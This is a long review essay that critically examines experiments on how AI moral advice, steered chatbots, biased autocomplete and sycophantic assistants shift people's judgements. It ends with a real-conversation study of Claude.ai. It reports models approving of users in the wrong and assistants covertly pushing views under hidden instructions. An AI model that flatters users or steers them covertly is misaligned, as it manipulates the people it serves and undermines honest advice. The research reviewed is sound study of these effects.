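Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow advice when it "seems good enough". People check it for obvious faults and, if they find none, adopt it without forming a view of the reasons. The researchers compare this to how people may glance over code from a language model just to see whether it is worth trying. They consider this a poor way to handle moral advice because it is unlikely to build moral understanding.

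The effects were modest, though. Across the two groups whose advice wasn't absurd, the average answer fell from 25 to 17, still on the uncle's side. The advice influenced people's answers but didn't dominate them, although some people who started near the middle may have crossed it.

### Whether this shows deference

The argument for deference in Study 3 is short.

1. If reasons were what persuaded people, a passage with good reasons would persuade them more than a passage with none.
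2. The passage with good reasons was no more persuasive.
3. So people were mainly responding to the fact that AdviceAI had recommended something.

The second step is less secure than it sounds, because failing to find a difference between two passages doesn't show that they worked equally well. The published averages imply that the passage with reasons moved people about 10 points and the passage without reasons about 7. The margin of error on that 3-point gap, calculated from the paper's test statistics, is roughly 4 points either way. The reasons may have added nothing, or as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of the bare recommendation.

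The first step can fail too, because people may supply the reasons themselves. The seller already knows that $300 is more than $200. A recommendation to take the money might prompt them to give that fact more weight, and a sentence about future tech upgrades adds little to the reason they already have. Someone who changes their answer this way hasn't deferred, because they are acting on a reason they can see. The restatement of the dilemma may have encouraged this by describing the online offer as "a new opportunity".

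The reaction to the squirrels shows that people read the passage and noticed nonsense, not how well they judge moral arguments. A harder test would use a plausible argument with a real flaw, such as the claim that a promise doesn't count until money changes hands. If people found that as persuasive as the sensible reasons, the case that they defer would be much stronger.

Researchers could also test moral understanding directly by asking participants, after the advice, whether the promise would still matter if the uncle had bought another laptop. Study 3 instead asked participants whether the reasons had made them rethink, but people can easily say yes without having done so.

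Study 3 shows fairly well that a recommendation can move people without an argument attached. It had no group that simply answered twice, so some of the movement could have been drift. But a general drift towards selfishness is unlikely to explain it, because answers moved in the opposite direction after the absurd passage, and after altruistic advice in Study 2.

In a second experiment, reported in *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) gave 1,269 people a dilemma about sacrificing a life, with advice that either included a short justification or didn't. Participants accepted reasoned advice no more readily than unreasoned advice, even when they believed it came from a moral advisor. The preprint had a bolder title, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), than the published version, which uses the phrase "can still influence".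 Since two different kinds of dilemma gave similar results, a few sentences of argument seem unlikely to make a large difference.

Another explanation in the paper is that advice gives people an easy way to escape a dilemma. Someone who dislikes both options may welcome anything that breaks the tie. This fits the weak effect of labels and reputations better than ordinary deference does, because people who defer to an expert usually care whether the expert is any good. Still, a seller who keeps the promise just to be done with the question understands the reasons no better than one who trusts the assistant.

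If advice works as an escape, it should work best on people who find decisions hard. Ikeda found some support for this, since people who reported difficulty making decisions and a habit of reconsidering them were more likely to change their answers after advice from either source. But Ikeda counted a change whenever someone's answer differed from the one they said they would have given without advice, and Krügel and colleagues had already shown that such reports are unreliable. The result may therefore mean that indecisive people are easier to influence, or only that they are more willing to admit being influenced.

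### A study in which reasons seemed to matter

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* appears to contradict these results. Researchers at Sberbank in Moscow asked 165 people to rate acts in 18 trolley-style dilemmas on a five-point scale. A control group answered without outside influence. The other participants first heard scripted answers from people on a video call secretly working with the researchers, from a synthetic voice that supposedly belonged to an AI, or from the same voice with a sentence or two of justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers differed from what most people would say.

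The paper measures how far each person's ratings were from a set of "predicted" answers, and treats a smaller distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that didn't. On this reading, reasons made the AI about as influential as a group of people.

However, the paper also says that the predicted answers came from the control group. If so, a small distance means that people answered much as they would have alone. The order would then reverse, and the AI that gave no reasons would have influenced people most. The paper's interpretation works only if "predicted" refers to the scripted answers.

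It is unclear from the description of the script which reading is right. According to the methods section, the scripted answers are deontological, but one sample justification recommends the option that "preserves more lives", and in an interview a participant complained about a machine that calculates how many people to save.

Participants also wrote their answers down privately after saying them aloud. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed sharply from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group whose AI gave reasons and 0.8% in the group whose AI gave none. The paper concludes that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds. But people who had ignored the AI would also have given matching answers, so this measure can't distinguish them from people the AI persuaded.

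Even if the paper's interpretation is correct, it could still fit with the idea that people accept advice that seems good enough. Participants would find most of the scripted answers wrong, and a wrong answer given without reasons in a robotic voice sounds like a malfunction. Several people who heard the AI without reasons told interviewers that it needed more training. A justification might have removed that suspicion. The laptop seller had less reason to be suspicious, because taking the better offer is fairly ordinary and even the passage without reasons ran to several polished sentences.

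On that account, reasons matter when a recommendation would otherwise look like a mistake. *Justification optional* is some evidence against this, because reasons made no difference there even though sacrificing a life is an unusual recommendation. The Moscow study had only about 40 people in each group. Until its scoring is clear, the two larger experiments deserve more weight.

### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

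Reasons might also affect which adviser a person chooses. Park and colleagues had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values, and used their scores to identify which option best fit each person's values in eight everyday dilemmas. Participants then read replies from three chatbots and chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. The table below paraphrases the replies for someone who values caring for others above achievement. The last column gives each chatbot's share of the choices across all eight dilemmas.

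| What the chatbot matches | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues take this to mean that people seeking advice may like to hear an alternative that appeals to their own values. But two of the chatbots recommended the option that the questionnaire had predicted, and together they received 60% of the choices. Only one recommended the other option, so the choices of people who preferred that option weren't split. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from general values and didn't ask for their own verdict, so some of the 40% may simply have chosen the chatbot that agreed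 with them.

Comparing the two chatbots that gave the same recommendation better isolates the effect of reasons. The chatbot that cited the person's own values was chosen only 2 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the weak effect of reasons in the laptop experiment, although choosing an adviser is different from changing one's mind.

The preference for the third chatbot disappeared when participants had to choose an adviser for new tasks without seeing its answer first. They could now also refuse all three, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a reply to a friend, and 38% about who should act on their behalf. People whose questionnaires showed a clearer ranking of the competing values were more likely to refuse all three for consulting and drafting. If the same is true outside the study, assistants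 may get most of their moral questions from people with the least settled priorities, who are presumably also the easiest to influence.

### Stated trust and actual influence

People often say they distrust moral advice from AI. Landes and colleagues cite Myers and Everett (2025), who found in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* that people rate human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones even when the advice is identical. Landes and colleagues found something similar in Study 1. Participants rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (58 against 51 out of 100), and trusted him more when the advice was altruistic. But they thought the advice itself was equally good whether it was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT, and it influenced them equally.

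In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that people rated a language model's unlabelled advice more highly than an expert's. People's distrust therefore seems to be directed at the AI as an adviser and to have little effect on how they respond to what it writes.

The other two studies by Landes and colleagues found similar gaps between what people reported and what they did. At the end of Study 2, participants who had used the useless version of AdviceAI said they were much less willing to follow its advice than those who had used the useful one, yet the final passage had moved both groups about equally. In Study 3, people who had read sensible reasons were more likely than those who had read none to say the reasons made them rethink their answer, but their answers didn't change significantly more. Ikeda also found no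 link between trust in AI and changing one's answer, but used the unreliable measure of change described above.

None of this is necessarily irrational. People rate their trust in the adviser in general, but their judgement about the laptop concerns one piece of advice, and people sometimes take a good suggestion from someone they don't much trust. This defence would be more convincing if including an argument had made a clear difference, because people who ignore the source to weigh the argument should be noticeably harder to persuade without one.

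Surveys that report distrust of AI moral advice are therefore weak evidence that people are safe from its influence. Telling users that they are talking to an AI is also unlikely to protect them much, since participants who knew the advice came from an AI followed it about as readily as those who believed a human had written it. Krügel and colleagues recommend teaching people about the limits of these systems, and *Justification optional* adds that people may need some ethical education.

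Distrust may still stop people from asking for advice in the first place. Everyone in the advised groups received advice whether they wanted it or not. Landes and colleagues suggest that artificial moral advisors may struggle to attract users and have only slight effects on behaviour. That would disappoint those who hope such advisors will improve people's judgement, and reassure their critics.

### Fluent wording as a cue

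Language models write smoothly whether or not they have a good argument. Krügel and colleagues described ChatGPT's arguments for and against the sacrifice as well phrased but not particularly deep, yet the arguments still persuaded people. The phrasing may be what persuaded them, though this result alone doesn't show that.

The passage about sentient laptops was as grammatical and confident as the others, but it drove people away. Fluency therefore isn't enough when the content is plainly absurd. None of these experiments compared polished advice with the same recommendation and reasons written in awkward prose, so it's unknown how much of the effect comes from style.

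If people look only for signs that something is wrong, good prose may remove some of the signs they would notice. The passage without reasons in Study 3 looked like considered advice, although most of it only repeated the question. A curt "sell it for $300" might have done worse, but Landes and colleagues kept the passages about the same length so that length wouldn't distort the comparison.

A check that catches fortune-telling squirrels will rarely catch anything an ordinary assistant writes. Both of GPT-4o's passages about the laptop would pass, as would both of the accurate but one-sided replies to the son worried about his mother's falls. A user who checks nothing else will tend to move towards whichever answer the assistant gives.

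As one remedy, Krügel and colleagues propose asking the chatbot for the arguments on the other side. The seller could do this with one more message, then compare the reasons in the two passages side by side. Participants could not do this in the experiments that measured whether advice changed their judgements, because they received advice on only one side of each dilemma and could not reply to it.

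## Experiments with whole conversations: assistants that press a view and assistants that agree

In a conversation, a user can object to the advice, and the assistant can answer the objection, try another argument or give in. Researchers have tested assistants that keep pressing a moral view and assistants that keep agreeing with the user.

### Twenty dilemmas with an assistant that argues from one theory

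Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two assistants on GPT-4o, one steered to argue from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. In Study 1, 124 people first answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the assistants, assigned at random, and gave their own verdict after each discussion. Participants averaged about 49 exchanges with the assistant, or two to three per dilemma. Two weeks after the discussions, they answered the dilemmas alone again.

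Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method Conway and Gawronski introduced in 2013, because counting how often people accept harm doesn't show why they accept it. Someone who approves of pushing the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or may not mind much about pushing. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the better outcome, so a utilitarian would accept it and a deontologist would reject it. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both would reject it.

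Let R₁ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects in the first set, and R₂ the share they reject in the second. The two scores are:

- utilitarian inclination: U = R₂ − R₁
- deontological inclination: D = R₁ / (1 − U)

U measures how much more readily the person accepts harm when it brings about the better outcome. D measures how often they reject harm when outcomes don't decide their answer. Suppose two people each reject five of the ten harmful acts in the first set. One rejects all ten in the second set, which gives U = 0.5 and D = 1. The other rejects only six, which gives U = 0.1 and D = 0.56. They gave the same number of utilitarian answers to the classic dilemmas, but the first person cares much more about both outcomes and avoiding harm.

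The paper reports the scores on a rescaled version, where zero is close to the average for the study.

| Assistant argued for | Inclination measured | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontology | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarianism | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarianism | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

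Each assistant raised the inclination it argued for and had no significant effect on the other inclination. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by a Cohen's d of 0.90 on deontological inclination and 0.98 on utilitarian inclination. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of people's scores, and 0.8 usually counts as large. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. People had kept about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian one.

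Lyu and colleagues suggest that how long a shift lasts may depend on the moral principle, because only the deontological shift faded significantly. But the two scores fell by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Study 1 had no neutral assistant and no group that worked alone throughout. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the two assistants, so the comparison between them is still fair, and it shows that the assistant's view made a substantial difference. It doesn't show how far either assistant moved people from where a neutral one would have left them.

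It is also unclear what lasted, because the final test reused the dilemmas that participants had already discussed. Someone who remembered deciding against an act could give the same answer again without having changed how they think about duties. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the effects of memory, and conclude that people internalised the arguments. Twenty new dilemmas would have been a better test of whether they had gained moral understanding.

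The scores also give some reason to doubt that the assistants dominated. In the averaging model, users who move towards an immovable assistant also move closer to one another, but these users hardly did. Among people who talked to the deontological assistant, the standard deviation of deontological scores, a measure of their spread, was 0.87 before the conversation and 0.84 after. For the utilitarian assistant, the spread of users' utilitarian scores rose from 0.78 to 0.95. Some of this spread is noise, and some people may have moved much further than others, but users clearly didn't all end up with the same view.

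### Whether the shift reached political opinions

Study 2 tested whether talking about dilemmas also changes what people think about policy. It had 274 participants in the US, about a third of whom answered the dilemmas without an assistant. Compared with that third, people who used the deontological assistant had higher deontological scores (d = 0.77) and lower utilitarian ones (d = −0.75). People who used the utilitarian assistant had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67) and similar deontological scores.

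All participants then read 11 proposed policies that the assistants had not discussed with them. These included abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the torture of terrorists. Participants rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, both from 1 to 7.

Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological assistant raised people's deontological inclination, which in turn lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with every policy except the death penalty. The largest such drop in agreement was 0.52 points, for abortion rights, and the other significant drops ranged from 0.22 to 0.44. The utilitarian assistant had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

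These figures are indirect effects, which multiply two estimates: how much the assistant raised people's deontological scores, and how much lower people with higher scores rate a policy. Random assignment supports the first estimate, but the second is only a correlation. For example, religious people may tend both to have high deontological scores and to oppose abortion, in which case raising someone's score wouldn't necessarily turn them against abortion. An indirect effect can also be significant when the groups' average policy ratings barely differ. Study 2 is therefore good evidence that the assistant changed people's answers to the dilemmas, but weaker evidence that it changed their political views.

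The list of affected policies is also odd, because few moral outlooks would lead someone to oppose abortion rights, gun restrictions and torture all at once. Lyu and colleagues explain it as a preference for leaving things as they are. The survey presented every policy as new, and someone worried about breaking a moral rule may hesitate to endorse a change. Some people may also say no more often whatever the question, which would raise their deontological scores when they reject harmful acts and lower their ratings of the policies. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking some participants about introducing a policy and others about repealing it.

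### An assistant that argues against the first answer

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, the steered assistant argued against whatever the user had just said rather than defending a moral theory. The study's 53 participants, whose average age was 23, rated eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

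After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the event with them and, following hidden instructions, pushed their rating towards the opposite end of the scale. If the rating was 5, the midpoint, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot made small talk about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the event again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

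| Conversation | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People's ratings moved in the direction the assistant pushed, but averages that began on the mild side of the midpoint stayed there, as did those that began on the severe side. The paper's results section gives an effect size of 2.27 for the strict group at follow-up, and its abstract gives 2.07. Both figures make the change look bigger than it does in points. Dividing the 1.48-point rise by the typical spread of the ratings gives an effect size a little under 1.

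Choosing the direction from the first rating creates a more serious problem, because regression to the mean can make the assistant look persuasive when it has had no effect. Suppose a student's settled view of the manager is 5, but they answer 4 half the time and 6 the other half. If they say 6 first, the assistant argues for leniency. Their next answer would average 5 even if the assistant had no effect, so it seems to have lowered the rating by a point. If they say 4 first, the assistant argues for strictness and seems to have raised the rating by a point.

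The small-talk rounds don't solve this in the paper's main comparisons, because they combine high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise, and the two cancel out. The paper's overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. It counts a fall from a high rating or a rise from a low one as a success in the rounds about the event, but in the small-talk rounds it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative.

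Teng and colleagues address the problem in their supplement by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, and the ratings the assistant tried to change moved significantly more than the matching small-talk ratings. The immediate effect therefore seems to be more than regression to the mean. The evidence is stronger for strictness (p = 0.008) than for leniency (p = 0.045), which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

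The supplement's analysis of the two-week follow-up is less convincing, because it covers only the change from the second rating to the third. Small-talk ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, as regression would predict, while the ratings that the assistant had already lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if the small-talk ratings fell and the persuaded ones did not, the gap between them shrank, so some of the lasting shift towards leniency is probably regression. The total change in persuaded ratings, from the first to the third, needed to be compared with the total change in matching small-talk ratings, and the supplement doesn't include that comparison. For shifts towards strictness, the difference between persuaded and matching ratings over those two weeks wasn't significant.

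The paper also claims that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but neither group's ratings changed significantly between the second rating and the third. Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties in a future study by choosing the direction at random.

Thinking about the event may also have changed participants' ratings by itself. Five minutes of considering a case from several sides could soften an extreme rating whichever way the assistant leaned, and the participants who talked about cats and dogs did not spend that time on the event. A third chatbot that discussed the event without arguing for a view would have shown how much of the change came from reflection.

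Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and these ratings changed much less. After the lenient conversations, people judged the acts less immoral but didn't want significantly milder punishments. Teng and colleagues note that their prompt targeted only immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgement. Another possible explanation is that the change was shallow, since someone who had come to see why the manager's conduct was excusable would probably want a lighter penalty too.

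The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive chatbot and the small-talk one as equally likeable and convincing. But people can still like a friend who they notice is trying to change their mind. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot had been trying to do would have tested their awareness more directly.

### Whether a human persuader would do as well

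Teng and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which people's conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days, and suggest that AI influence may last longer than human influence. But conforming to other people's opinions is different from discussing a case for five minutes, so the contrast may have little to do with AI.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) offers a more direct comparison, between an AI and 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, about half as much as the AI, whose effect was 5.9 points larger. Canvassers who are used to hearing a voice or seeing a face may have been at a disadvantage in text, but text is also how most people use assistants.

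### Biased writing assistants and the effect of warnings

An assistant can influence people without discussing the question with them. In a study that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people wrote about social issues while an AI offered to complete their sentences with suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Someone asked whether the death penalty should be legal might see a suggestion that opposed it.

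People who saw the suggestions reported attitudes closer to the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a sample of about 2,500 people and a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. That counts against the simplest explanation, that people come to believe what they have just written. Reading the start of an argument may have been enough to sway them, as a bare recommendation was in the laptop experiment.

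Few participants noticed the bias. Most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to The Transmitter. Telling them about the bias before or after the task didn't protect them from its influence. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team, because both kinds of message had given people some protection in earlier research on misinformation.

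Warnings worked better in another study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In it, 2,144 people in the US talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The conversation reduced belief in the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who read the strongest warning. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% abandoned it altogether without the warning, compared with 22% with it.

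Transcripts suggest that the warning worked by leading people to argue with the assistant rather than simply dismiss it, since those who had read the strongest version wrote more and argued more. Warnings may have failed with the writing assistants partly because someone who sees a suggested ending to their own sentence has nobody to argue with. The partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than a general note that AI models have biases, perhaps because they told people which way the assistant would lean and gave them a reason to resist it.

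*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports another partial success, on classification tasks with correct answers. In two experiments, warnings led people to follow fewer of an AI's biased recommendations. In a third, warned people still followed the AI's wrong suggestions while it was helping them, but they repeated its bias less when they later worked alone. Moral questions rarely have an answer that people can check, so a user who has been warned about errors is less able to identify them.

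A warning can also block good influence. On the economic questions, the assistant argued for the consensus among economists, so people who resisted it more kept more of their mistaken beliefs. A warning that assistants lean towards keeping promises might protect the laptop seller from being steered, or give them an excuse to take the $300.

### How often assistants approve of what users did

Lyu and colleagues see a paradox in giving assistants moral principles, because principles meant to restrain an assistant may also reshape its users' morality. They ask whether assistants should adapt to each user's moral framework. Like an advisor built on the user's own values, such an assistant might do little more than approve of what the user had already done.

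Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of approval, which they call social sycophancy, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. It includes support for the user's actions, outlook and self-image, and can occur when the assistant contradicts what the user says. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", a sycophantic assistant might reply that they did what was right for them.

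The researchers put three sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Counting only replies that took a clear position, they measured the share that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Questions | Number | Human endorsement | Average result for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | "48% higher" than humans |
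| Posts from r/AmItheAsshole whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | None given | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from a human rate of zero. On that reading, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of their clear replies to requests for advice, compared with 39% for humans.

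The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts that the forum had condemned, so any approval from a model would exceed it. The rates for the other two sets exclude replies that took no clear position. For the typical model, the rate for personal advice is based on about 885 of 3,027 replies, and the rate for harmful acts on about 1,432 of 6,560. Someone who asks for advice may often get an answer that neither approves nor disapproves.

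Even so, half is a high approval rate for people a forum had found to be in the wrong. Free-form replies in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit also seldom blamed the narrator alone. Newer models have since replaced many of those Cheng and colleagues tested, so today's rates may be higher or lower.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom a Reddit forum had blamed in a quarrel. They read one reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an assistant that the researchers had modified to approve or disapprove.

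Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the average difference between people who received approval and those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
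| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, eight-turn conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels. People who remember a quarrel can weigh the assistant's opinion against their own memories, while people who imagine one know only what the researchers tell them. Participants' letters to the other person in the quarrel showed a similar pattern. Of those whose assistant had disapproved, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose assistant had approved.

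The wording and the label made no significant difference to either judgement. People trusted a reply more when they believed a human had written it, but it influenced them no more than the same reply labelled as AI. This matches the results for single-message advice. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. Some participants called the sycophantic assistants "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the assistants had only repeated their views back to them. These users took the agreement for an independent opinion, although the Bayesian models show that agreement from someone who always agrees carries no information.

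An exploratory analysis suggests one way approval might have its effect. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Suppose the laptop seller has sold to the stranger and the uncle has stopped returning their calls. An assistant could tell the seller that $300 was a fair price and that they have a right to look after their own finances. Both points may be true, but they give the seller no reason to think about how the uncle found out.

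### Whether agreement did harm or disapproval did good

The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show which assistant changed people's minds. Suppose people who received approval rated themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right, and people who received disapproval rated themselves 4. If both groups would have answered 4 without an assistant, sycophancy made people more self-righteous. If both would have answered 5, sycophancy had no effect, and the disapproving assistant made people more self-critical.

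Cheng and colleagues report that people often read neutral replies as approval, which may explain why a neutral reply would have made a poor baseline. But a group that talked to no assistant, or a rating before the conversation, could still have shown whether approval made people less willing to make amends, disapproval made them more willing, or both. Until somebody runs that comparison, the safest conclusion is that people who hear approval end up less willing to make amends than people who hear disapproval.

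That is also evidence that an assistant can improve moral judgement, at least for the imagined quarrels. If the forum was right to blame these people, disapproving replies led more participants to the right conclusion than approving ones did. Enoch's and Sliwa's defences of deference require an adviser who knows better than the user or doesn't share the user's stake in the outcome, and the assistant here seems to have been one.

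The real quarrels are harder to judge, since nobody established who was at fault. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous, relatively low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Someone who always gives in first may need an assistant to tell them they have done enough, and a rule that assistants should push everyone to apologise would serve that person badly.

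Participants preferred the assistant that approved of them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Preferences like these can cause training on people's ratings to reward flattery, and users may have a similar effect if they stop using assistants that tell them to apologise.

### How the two kinds of influence compare

The experiments used different scales, but dividing each shift by the distance between the ends of its scale allows a rough comparison.

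| Source | What the assistant did | What people rated | Immediate shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Pressed for strictness | Immorality of an act | 1.25 of 8 points | 16% |
| Teng and colleagues | Pressed for leniency | Immorality of an act | 0.50 of 8 points | 6% |
| Particle.news | Suggested biased text | A social issue | About 0.5 of 4 points | About 13% |
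| Cheng and colleagues | Approved instead of disapproving | Being in the right in a real quarrel | 1.04 of 6 points | 17% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approved instead of disapproving | Willingness to repair a real quarrel | 0.49 of 6 points | 8% |

The last two rows measure the gap between assistants that pushed people in opposite directions, so each assistant may have moved people only about half that far. None of these shifts would move a typical user from one end of a scale to the other. They would matter most to someone who started near the middle, such as a seller who was undecided about the uncle.

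Only the studies of steered assistants in moral conversations checked whether the effects lasted. Lyu and colleagues offer the stronger evidence that they did, for two weeks and on dilemmas that people had already discussed. Cheng and colleagues report no follow-up, so the effect of approval might be gone by the next morning. Even a brief effect could do harm if the seller decides that evening not to call the uncle. The effect could also build up, since people say they would return to an assistant that approves of them, and a user who brought it every quarrel would be told each time that they were right.

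People did not clearly recognise the influence in any of these experiments, although the evidence varies in quality. The best evidence comes from the writing-assistant study, in which most participants called biased suggestions balanced. Teng and colleagues inferred a lack of awareness from ratings of likeability and persuasiveness. Participants who chatted with a sycophantic assistant presumably knew that it agreed with them, but some did not realise that it would have agreed with almost anyone.

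The steered assistants differed from ordinary ones. Lyu and colleagues' assistants argued from the same theory in all 20 dilemmas, whereas audits suggest that an ordinary assistant's verdicts vary with the wording, so its influence on different questions may partly cancel out. Teng and colleagues' assistant had to learn each user's opinion and then oppose it, but ordinary assistants seem to agree with users much more often than they oppose them. These two studies therefore mainly show what an operator could achieve by giving an assistant hidden instructions. An ordinary assistant might have a similar effect if it leaned the same way on many questions, as the models in Cheung and colleagues' audit did by favouring inaction.

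Cheng and colleagues came closer to ordinary use, because participants talked about their own lives and the sycophantic assistant endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Their disapproving assistant was unusual. None of these conversation experiments on moral questions included an unmodified commercial assistant. Adding one alongside the steered versions and a group that worked alone would have been easy, and would show how much an ordinary assistant influences people and whether it moves them towards its own view or makes them surer of theirs.

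## Records of real conversations: what happens outside the laboratory

Records of real conversations show how people use unmodified commercial assistants. These people chose their own questions, and the answers had real consequences for them, but nobody randomly assigned them to an assistant or asked for their views beforehand.

The largest study of this kind used a random sample of 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, had language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining 110,233.

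### How often people hand over moral judgement

The scale for value judgement distortion potential has four levels.

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for such judgements, and the assistant becomes the arbiter of right and wrong |
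| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant |

A seller who asked the AI once about the promise to their uncle, then made up their own mind, would probably count as a mild case. The rating would be higher if the seller also asked about the neighbour's van and a friend's unpaid loan, and accepted the AI's verdict every time.

The scale doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right. Suppose a woman whose husband hits her keeps asking whether she is wrong to leave him. If the assistant firmly says no each time, the conversation could get a higher rating, although she may be right to rely on the assistant if fear and guilt are distorting her judgement. A high rating therefore shows that someone is relying on the assistant, which may be good or bad for them.

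Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem was reality distortion potential, meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs about the world. It was found in 0.076% of conversations. Severe value judgement distortion potential was less common but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In the paper's example of a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be between 10,000 and 76,000 such conversations daily.

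Moderate cases seem to be much more common. The paper analyses 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe value judgement cases in detail. If those are all the cases in the sample, they make up about one in 190 conversations.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of three kinds of distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. The 8% includes reality distortion potential and action distortion potential, where users leave value-laden actions to the assistant, for example by having it write their messages to a partner. The share of relationship conversations in which people handed over moral judgement must therefore be 8% or less. But the overall rates understate how often people with personal questions hand over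 moral judgement, because software development made up about 40% of the conversations.

### Verdicts on people who are absent

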